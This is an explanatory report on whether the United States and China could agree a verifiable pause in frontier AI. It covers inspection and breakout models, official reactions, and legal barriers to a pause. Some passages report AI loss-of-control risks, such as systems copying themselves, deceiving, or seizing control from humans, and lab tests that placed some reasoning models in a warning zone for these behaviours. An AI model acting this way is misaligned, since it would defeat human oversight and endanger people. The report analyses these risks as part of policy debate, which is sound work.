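The 15% risk is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base partly on a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. With a 5% risk, the threshold between equals would be 2.9. The model also makes a more generous assumption, that countries that pause still build superintelligence eventually and it is always safe. If a pause made it only somewhat safer, the case for pausing would be weaker.

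Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, which would move the world towards a stable pause. Their evidence is mostly Western: open letters, American polls, a Biden executive order and new safety institutes. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which China signed, is an exception. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether both countries are racing, because so far only Washington seems to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If Beijing values winning that race less than these models assume, it would also be less tempted to cheat.

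### How much inspection would deter cheating?

None of these models includes inspectors, although the Trust world depends on what each country knows about the other. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that an AI treaty would be unstable because "breakout" (secretly racing ahead) would be too easy. Gan's game tests that claim by adding inspections to a prisoner's dilemma.

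The payoffs come from a handful of assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control over AI is worth another 4, which the countries share equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The four payoffs are then:

- both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- successful breakout: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
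- race: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- waiting while the rival breaks out: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

The countries first agree on how much monitoring to pay for. If one of them then cheats, inspectors uncover it at an average rate of m findings per month. To be useful, a finding has to come within the response window, w, which is the time a country has to detect and answer a secret advance before its rival gains a decisive position. The chance of that is

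1 − e^(−m × w)

A cheat whom inspectors catch in time ends up in a race worth 1.0, and one who escapes gets 3.2. If q is the chance of timely detection, cheating does not pay when

3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q ≤ 2.5

so q has to be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

Such unreliable detection is enough because a country that cheats could lose more than it could gain. A successful breakout adds 0.7 to the country's payoff of 2.5, while a failed one subtracts 1.5. The response window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so a detection rate of only 0.032 per month is needed. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme.

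But at a 32% detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. That rate protects a government from a rival that calculates as Gan assumes, though much less from one that overrates its chances of success or wants control more badly. If control were worth 8 instead of 4, for example, the detection rate would have to reach 50%.

The countries could improve detection by monitoring more, but only up to a limit. Each gains 1.5 from cooperating rather than racing and loses 27 × m to monitoring, where m is the number of findings per month, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings per month. At that limit, inspectors would catch only 49% of breakouts in time. Cutting a breakout's chance of success to 10% would require 0.19 findings per month, which the countries would accept only if the loss from monitoring were about 70% smaller. The agreement would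 therefore be inadequate from the start for a government that wants to be fairly sure of catching a cheat, and not just to make cheating not worth the risk.

Detection also deters cheating only if the other country responds to it. In Gan's example the other country would respond, because restarting is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth 0.6. The American defence think tank NIPP (2026), however, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. With the most monitoring that both countries would pay for, China would gain by cheating unless it expected Washington to respond to at least about two-thirds of violations detected in time.

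Extreme danger can also make a threat to respond less believable. In Gan's simulations, a race carries an 80% risk, twice the 40% discussed above. At 80%, a country that discovered a breakout would do better to keep waiting than to join the race, and its rival would know this. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers this risk, so the threat to restart becomes believable after 6.1 months, and cooperation then holds until month 10.4. More fear of AI therefore doesn't always make a pause easier to keep, because it discourages countries from punishing a cheat as well as from cheating.

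### Why the response window shrinks

A pause stops new models, but companies would still buy chips to run the existing ones. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, which is enough to double the speed of a research programme every year. The gap between the two countries' best models stays frozen, but a secret programme that starts later can close it sooner. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring the countries need:

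| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of cooperating after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Their preference switches at month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months. A fixed inspection standard would go out of date even sooner. At the start of the pause, it is enough to find a breakout within ten months, but a year later that would be too slow because the follower could catch up in 8.61 months.

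An agreement that also stopped compute from growing would keep the window open. That would be a much bigger sacrifice, because companies need more chips to serve more customers. Gan considers several other changes, and the last month in which cooperation can hold varies widely:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
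| Monitoring costs twice as much | never holds |
| A country needs two months to restart after a finding | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader could win by breaking out too, and its window shrinks as well | 12.4 |

Cheaper monitoring helps because the countries can afford more of it as the window shrinks. At half the cost, cooperation holds until month 31.8. A breakout started after that could not succeed before the planned 36-month pause ends.

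Matched safety research makes cooperation more valuable. In Gan's simulations, the follower normally does less safety work than the leader, and bringing it up to the leader's level cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by 32%. Applying that cut to the game lowers the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8% and raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Both countries then have less reason to cheat and are willing to pay more for monitoring. Inspecting the safety work would add to monitoring costs, but the agreement would still last longer than it would without matched research, as long as those costs rose by less than 27%.

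The balance between the two countries matters at least as much. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but models six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and neither country would agree to that at the original cost, even at the start. A pause would therefore be harder to arrange than it is now if China closed the compute gap. But a very large American lead might not help either. If the leader could expect 60% of control in a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would last only until month 2.9. The Leuven model has a similarly reluctant laggard.

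Gan says these dates do not estimate how long a real treaty would last. The values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, and doubling the value of control would end cooperation at about month 11 instead of month 18.9. The follower's window comes from the catch-up model, but the leader's 12-month window is an assumption. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss even if the original leader could later recover. The example covers one decision at a time, whereas real governments would renew and renegotiate the deal, which could make cooperation easier.

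Monitoring that is good enough and cheap enough can make a joint pause possible, but racing remains an equilibrium. If each country expects the other to break the agreement, each does best to break it first. Both governments would therefore still have to believe, when the pause began, that the other would keep it.

### When openness is dangerous in itself

The monitoring cost in Gan's game is a cost in resources. But Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that countries refuse inspections because inspectors might learn things that would help an enemy. They say money is seldom the obstacle, since inspectors cost very little compared with weapons and wars.

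In Coe and Vaynman's model, one country may build weapons and the other may monitor it. A deal is possible only if monitoring can reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring country would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Sometimes satellites and spies provide enough information by themselves, and the countries don't face this tradeoff.

The model also provides an answer to Aschenbrenner. Coe and Vaynman find that if openness revealed nothing of military value, a deal would be possible however tempting a breakout was and however slow the response. With perfect monitoring, a country would know about a breakout at once and would be no worse off than if it had never signed. Gan is more pessimistic because better monitoring costs more in Gan's game. If Coe and Vaynman are right about budgets, the question for AI is how much an inspection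 would reveal.

This can wreck a deal even when there are no weapons to find, as happened in Iraq under Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 and could have proved it by letting inspectors go everywhere. But the office that concealed the programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to the sensitive sites, and Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

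Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit aircraft. Battleships took years to build, in the open, so spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have needed intrusive inspections. Britain resisted such inspections partly because they would have revealed how poorly armed it was. Coe and Vaynman calculate that arms races in the settings they studied account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

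The largest AI data centres are hard to hide, like battleships, but a forbidden training run uses the same chips as ordinary commercial work, much as a civilian factory could build bombers. Data centres also contain secrets unrelated to the pause, such as model weights, customers' data and perhaps military projects. Because the United States leads, inspectors who picked up American methods could help Chinese developers advance faster, which would shorten the response window that the inspections were meant to protect. Halving the cost of monitoring would therefore extend a pause only if the cheaper methods did not also expose more secrets.

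Negotiators can ease the conflict by changing what inspectors see. In the first round of talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The final deal gave inspectors much narrower access. At a missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Comparable techniques for AI chips would have to detect banned training runs without revealing the details of permitted ones. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by leadership changes or unrest inside a rival country can also make arms control possible.

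## What do China, the United States and Chinese AI companies say about slowing down?

Neither the Chinese nor the US government accepted the slowdown that Amodei proposed in September 2026. Chinese officials and state media objected to how the proposal treated China, while President Trump objected to slowing down at all. Neither side addressed a joint pause in which both countries stop on the same terms and can check each other's compliance.

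### Beijing's first response

Amodei's first pacing essay appeared on Saturday 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it the same weekend. Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (KPBS, 2026), an NPR report. He wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but he also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He also wanted a crackdown on chip smuggling and on China's remote use of data centres abroad, Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

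China's Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied on the Monday that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He neither accepted nor rejected a joint slowdown. The Chinese version of his reply is more ambiguous. In Xinhua's *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益*, Wu and Cao (2026) reported that he criticised the spreading of "threat narratives", which their headline calls AI threat narratives. Amodei had warned about both AI and a Chinese lead in it, so Guo may have been dismissing either fear or both.

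The ministry had sounded milder in June. The day after Anthropic published its conditional pause clause, another spokesperson, Mao Ning, called AI a new challenge that humanity must face together and said it should not become an arena of confrontation. Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) describes the question Mao was answering only as one about AI, so Mao may not have been responding to Anthropic.

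A post in August by Yuyuantantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, came closer to setting terms. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* reported that, before planned talks between the two governments, the account insisted that all participants would have to draw the line jointly. The account also accused Claude of covertly monitoring users and argued that American frontier models had developed "in a distorted direction". The post doesn't bind the Chinese government, but it suggests that Beijing would resist limits that Washington or an American company had already written.

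### Washington's response

Trump dismissed the warnings on 13 September as the work of "very negative forces". He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. The next day he posted that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and only China was happy about it. He added that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. RedState's *Trump: ‘Sick Conspiracy’ Against AI and Data Centers Only Helps China* (2026) also quotes him as saying the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

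The government had recently used some of that power when, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from every customer, as Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) recounts. The order did not restrict the development of new models.

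Other Republican leaders were less dismissive of the risks but made the same argument about China. Vice President JD Vance said that the administration wanted to regulate AI "smartly" while competing with China, according to Black Enterprise's *Trump Condemns Warnings From AI Experts As A ‘Sick Conspiracy’* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold companies accountable for what they build. But he warned that "nothing else will matter" if Beijing takes the lead, as ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) reported.

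Most of these objections are to a slowdown that would make the United States lose its lead, and they would be weaker if China verifiably joined. Trump's objection is the exception, because he doesn't accept that AI needs any guardrail apart from the president.

American politicians can also be criticised for discussing the subject with Chinese experts. Allies of the technology industry criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on AI's "existential threat" with two Chinese scholars. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) described China as an all-purpose bogeyman in American arguments against slowing down.

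### Can Washington ask for restraint and restrict chips at the same time?

The fullest Chinese objection came from Global Times, a state newspaper owned by the Communist Party's People's Daily. According to its commentary, which Beijing Daily republished on 13 September, Amodei's plan is for the United States to first choke off China's technology to widen the gap, and only then seek conditional talks on slowing down together. Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) lists three measures as containment: the ban on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, and better protection of model weights from theft. The last is an odd complaint, since any company with private weights has reason to guard them, whatever it thinks of China.

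Global Times called loss of control over AI a problem that all of humanity shares. It argued that China is one of the largest and most open suppliers of AI, so excluding Chinese companies would make loss of control more likely and make the slowdown meaningless. That last point is close to what Anthropic's June article said.

Lizzi Lee, who studies China at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told NPR that each country wants to make sure the other can't cut it off from essential technology. If Washington wants China's help with frontier safety while limiting its access to compute, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

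Chinese suspicion predates the September essay. In an interview published by Fudan University as *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong, deputy director of a Fudan research centre, discussed almost a decade of American restrictions. They began when the first Trump administration blacklisted the telecoms company Huawei, and they continued under President Biden. The current administration has reportedly considered banning Chinese models outright. In an article on 13 September, Chen Yixin, China's Minister of State Security, listed such restrictions among the six main risks of AI. He accused unnamed countries of using national security as a pretext to control technology and monopolise standards, according to JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026).

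A dispute over distillation had worsened relations just before the essay appeared. On 8 September three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation the next day, in a statement translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). NPR reported that the ministry called distillation a common practice and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* records the ministry's earlier response to American threats of sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3. Amodei's request for action on distillation therefore looked to Beijing like support for a campaign already under way.

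The American reply is that the United States needs its lead to slow down safely. Slowing down uses up some of that lead, and a country with a small one could fall behind as soon as its rival refused to join or cheated. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too. In its paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models and urges democracies not to squander their advantage in it.

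In early 2025, long before he called for a slowdown, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made chip controls even more important. This weakens the charge of a hidden agenda, because he had openly argued for controls for more than a year and a half. But it also means that Anthropic did not design the controls as part of a joint slowdown. Anthropic has never said that it would support lifting them if China joined one.

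The two sides are partly arguing about different slowdowns, one that the United States undertakes alone and one that it agrees with China. Chip controls help the United States to slow down alone, and they limit the damage if China breaks an agreement. They do much less to make China want an agreement, and in the Leuven model a country that is far behind is more reluctant to pause. But lifting the controls would give China more compute, so it could catch up sooner and inspectors would have less time to find a secret project.

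Restrictions also give China more reason to make its own chips. Chen's remedies include more research on AI chips and software, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*. Huawei is short of memory, so this is unlikely to close the gap soon, but the more chips China makes itself, the less Washington could offer or withhold in a negotiation.

### What do Chinese experts think?

Several Chinese analysts regard the slowdown proposals as a business tactic. Qi (2026) collected their views for Global Times in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said American companies had grown nervous as Chinese models improved and were trying to stop competitors from catching up. He did not expect the calls to become policy: "No company will actually slow down." Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, thought talk of runaway AI gave companies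 a face-saving excuse for huge investments that had not produced an overwhelming lead.

Ma sees a slowdown as a plot to hold China back, while Trump sees it as a plot to help China win. Each could be right about a particular version. China would gain ground if American companies slowed down alone, but a slowdown that tightened chip controls and required equal restraint from China could preserve the American lead.

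In Fudan University's more detailed June analysis, Yao Xu and four colleagues note that Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before it published the pause clause, and released two new models five days after publication. They suggest that the warnings strengthened the company's reputation for safety while showing investors how capable its models were. A pause might also protect Anthropic from new competitors. These are reasonable grounds for doubting the company's motives, but its warnings could be correct even if it profits from them.

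Their practical objections are stronger. Companies can claim to have slowed down while still improving models internally, and improvements to algorithms are hard to detect from outside. Governments would also need a long time to negotiate a pause, and several generations of models could appear in the meantime, so the agreement might be out of date when it took effect. The researchers add that a pause could never cover the thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups working on AI. That objection matters less if the pause covers only frontier models, because few of these groups have enough compute to train them.

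Yao and colleagues are especially concerned about Anthropic's links with the US government. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies to use their AI on classified networks. Citing the Financial Times, Yao and colleagues report that Anthropic sent six engineers to the National Security Agency (NSA) to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. They conclude that companies cannot solve the problem without governments to enforce an agreement, and that a pause led by companies could become a tool of international competition. They do not discuss how China's military uses AI, which would create the same difficulty for American inspectors.

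Other Chinese experts are more open to cooperation. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher whom Qi also interviewed, blamed American zero-sum thinking for the rivalry but said that no country could handle AI's challenges alone and that the major economies needed to coordinate. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua University, went further in July 2025, when he joined Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers in a statement in Shanghai that called for verifiable red lines to keep advanced AI under human control.

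### Does China worry about losing control of AI?

China's continued AI development doesn't prove that its government is unconcerned about AI escaping human control, because a government can fear both AI and falling behind. Anthropic's staff, for example, warn of catastrophe and keep building more capable models. Still, people often argue that China isn't worried. The American commentator Hanania asked why China is not already trying to slow AI research, since its government readily uses force to prevent potential harms. One possible answer is that it sees little danger.

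Chinese officials have publicly acknowledged the danger. In March 2026 a Defence Ministry spokesperson, Jiang Bin, said people must keep control of AI weapons to avoid "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about American pressure on companies to allow unrestricted military use, so he was also criticising Washington. At the World AI Conference in July, Xi Jinping asked how humans should coexist with machines that begin to think. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) reports that he wanted human wisdom and international consensus to guide AI's development.

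Technical guidance is more explicit than these speeches. China's national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. It warns that future systems might acquire outside resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from humans. A second version, in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework has no legal force of its own.

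Chen's article points the other way. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* calls it the most senior and most detailed Chinese statement so far on AI's security risks, and loss of control is not among the six that he lists. They are:

- threats to political security, such as deepfakes and automated propaganda
- more powerful cyberattacks, for which he cites Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber
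- espionage and leaks of data
- foreign restrictions on technology
- disruption to society and its laws
- changes in warfare

Some of the risks Chen describes come close to loss of control. In discussing leaks, he warns that attackers could take over AI agents that have permission to operate a user's device. In discussing social disruption, he mentions opaque algorithms and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible. But his main concern is what hostile people could do with AI, partly because a minister in charge of counter-espionage would naturally concentrate on foreign threats. His omission of loss of control is therefore weaker evidence of what other parts of the government believe.

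His article still matters for a pause because his ministry would probably help decide whether foreign inspectors could enter Chinese data centres. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told The New York Times that Beijing was approaching AI safety as a contest. He took the article as a signal that China would not compromise its political security or control of its data for an international safety agreement. If he is right, Beijing could agree that AI is dangerous and still refuse inspections.

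Chen also does not propose slowing down as a remedy. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, translates him as calling innovation "the primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". He wants a platform for supervising AI, earlier warnings of risks, regular safety guidance for companies and more international cooperation. The government's AI Plus programme aims to spread AI through industry, science, public services and government. China does worry about loss of control, but its leaders have not shown that they worry enough to give up any development.

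### What have Chinese companies promised?

In December 2024, before the September proposals, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drafted by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to test models for dangers, protect data, disclose more about their models' abilities and limits, and study the safety of frontier systems. The commitments do not define a level of danger at which a company would have to stop.

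Zhipu had already gone further at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where it agreed, along with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, to set thresholds for intolerable risks and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them. This promise does not depend on what competitors do, so on paper it is stronger than Anthropic's conditional pause clause. But Zhipu did not publish its thresholds by the agreed deadline of February 2025, and neither did some signatories outside China. Without published thresholds, outsiders cannot tell when the promise would require Zhipu to stop.

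The most detailed Chinese rules on when to stop AI work come from researchers. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier AI risks. It covers misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and loss of control through deception, self-replication or unsupervised AI research. Test results place a model in a green, yellow or red zone. Developers can deploy a green model with routine monitoring, while a yellow one needs stronger safeguards and restricted use. A red result means suspending deployment, development or both.

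The laboratory then tested recent Chinese and American models and found none in the red zone. Some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for self-replication or deception. Chinese researchers have worked out when a developer should stop and can test for it, but the framework is voluntary, so a company might not stop if its model reached the red zone.

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence and that AI would improve itself in the final stage of development. Alibaba's plan therefore included self-improving AI, which Favaro and Clark treat as a reason to prepare for a pause. That November, Chen Deli, a DeepSeek researcher, told a conference that he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. His main worry was that AI would take over people's jobs, and he did not propose a pause.

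### Would China sign and then cheat?

Sceptics also claim that China would sign a pause agreement and secretly carry on. Nobody has tested this, because the two governments have never had such an agreement. The distillation campaigns are weak evidence for the claim. If the American accusations are right, the campaigns show that Chinese companies will evade an American company's rules when the reward is large, but those companies were not breaking a promise their government had made.

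An agreement on hacking is a closer comparison. In September 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to benefit its companies. The American security company FireEye found that Chinese break-ins had fallen sharply by mid-2016, although the decline had begun about a year before the deal. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The agreement did not include inspections, so this record supports some distrust, particularly of promises that also lack them. It doesn't show what China would do if cheating were likely to be discovered, or if China believed that a secret AI project endangered it too.

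Chinese analysts suspect the United States of the same thing. Ma told Global Times that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". The Fudan researchers' concern about classified military networks gives that suspicion a practical basis, because Chinese inspectors would have no obvious way to see what American companies were doing on those networks.

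## Can companies make such a commitment themselves, or must governments act?

Any company can slow down on its own and announce that it has done so. A binding agreement between an American and a Chinese developer would almost certainly need both governments, because American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky and both countries restrict the evidence that would prove compliance.

To see where the problems arise, suppose a developer in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, makes a deal with one in Hangzhou, the home of DeepSeek and Alibaba. For six months, neither will train a model using more than an agreed amount of compute. They will exchange records of their training runs and let inspectors into their data centres, and either may exceed the limit if the other cheats.

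### Agreeing to stop

An agreement between the two companies to stop training could itself break American law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, whatever the companies' reasons. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could put a joint pause in this category, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

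Safety might not work as a defence even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient with AI, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside the deal. But a company could spend years in court finding out, and would owe triple damages if it lost.

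The features that would make a pause trustworthy also make it easier to attack in court, because written commitments, duties to notify, inspections and penalties for cheating are all evidence of an agreement. Felstead sees little risk in the version of Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme in which each company decides for itself under public pressure, and a lot in the version in which companies sign a formal agreement. A shared auditor is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's work. *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026), by the American law firm Holland & Knight, suggests that a court would look more favorably on an arrangement in which companies research safety together and set their own timelines, which would be useful but would not be a pause.

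Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the first lawsuit on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first pacing essay. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, Associated Press, 2026), the plaintiffs say that the companies coordinated mostly on the day of the essay, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed it. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

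The plaintiffs still have to show an agreement, and endorsing a proposal isn't the same as agreeing to carry it out. But their argument should worry anyone drafting a conditional pause clause, because a company that says it will stop if its rivals stop has made something close to an offer, and a rival that makes the same promise could appear to accept it. A company that promises to slow down regardless of what its rivals do avoids this problem.

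Amodei had expected antitrust trouble. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), he wrote that the government didn't need to join talks between the companies but should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before beginning.

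Altman is probably right about much safety work. Since 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), have told companies they can generally share technical information about cyber threats. AI companies could share information about model vulnerabilities or misuse in much the same way. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the 2014 policy doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate their pace of development or release dates, which a pause requires.

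Neither agency seems eager to grant an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. As of mid-September, none had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Bloomberg report in Spanish. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption. Smaller companies have objected too. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, wrote in response to Amodei's essay that a few commercially aligned companies should not write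 the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press report.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One expert noted that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a company's planned arrangement.

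Agency guidance would help less than this suggests, because it limits only what the agencies do. Courts may find it persuasive, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue. The guidance that most of the experts favour would not have stopped the September lawsuit.

The Hangzhou developer would not be exempt from American antitrust law, since the Sherman Act also covers foreign companies whose agreements substantially affect American commerce. China has a similar law. Article 17 of its Anti-Monopoly Law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology or products, which describes a pause quite closely. The law exempts some agreements that serve the public interest, such as those for environmental protection or disaster relief. A company could argue that an agreement to prevent an AI catastrophe also qualifies, but it would have to persuade the Chinese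 authorities.

### Exchanging evidence

The San Francisco developer could probably report its total chips and electricity use to its partner without a licence, since the partner would learn nothing about building AI from the figures. More detailed evidence is harder to share because US export rules cover "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, such as an advanced AI chip. The developer might therefore need a licence to explain how it runs a large cluster. The rules are stricter still for companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which has included Zhipu since January 2025.

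In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and it formally removed the requirement in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

But the government can still restrict a particular model by letter. Its June order against Anthropic required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even remotely. The law firm Mayer Brown says this was new, because the Commerce Department had previously advised that using cloud software remotely was not an export (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Mondaq, 2026). A customer has challenged the order in court. Until the law is clearer, the San Francisco developer can't be sure that the evidence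 it promises to share in January will still be legal to share in March.

In China, the Hangzhou developer would have to comply with separate rules on data and technology. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, explains that a company may have to account for the technology in a model even if the data used to train it never leaves the country.

The data rules come mainly from the Data Security Law of 2021. It gives special protection to "important data", which the cyberspace regulator defines broadly as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A company that wants to send such data abroad must first pass the regulator's security assessment. "Core data" is narrower and more sensitive. Training records that include either kind could be very difficult to send to San Francisco.

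The technology rules are becoming stricter. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export the core technology of any model that meets one of these tests:

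- its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, another name for weights
- it ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety

Core technology includes weights, source code, training methods and key checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Inspectors would want the code and checkpoints so they could work out when a training run began and whether it continued after the pause. No Chinese model had passed the compute threshold by 20 October, but Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max was one of four that passed the size threshold. DeepSeek's models were smaller but could still qualify through a ranking.

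Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the proposal exempts AI technology that is already public. A Hangzhou developer that publishes its weights could show them to anyone. But the weights would reveal little about its current work, since Chinese developers usually keep their training code and data private.

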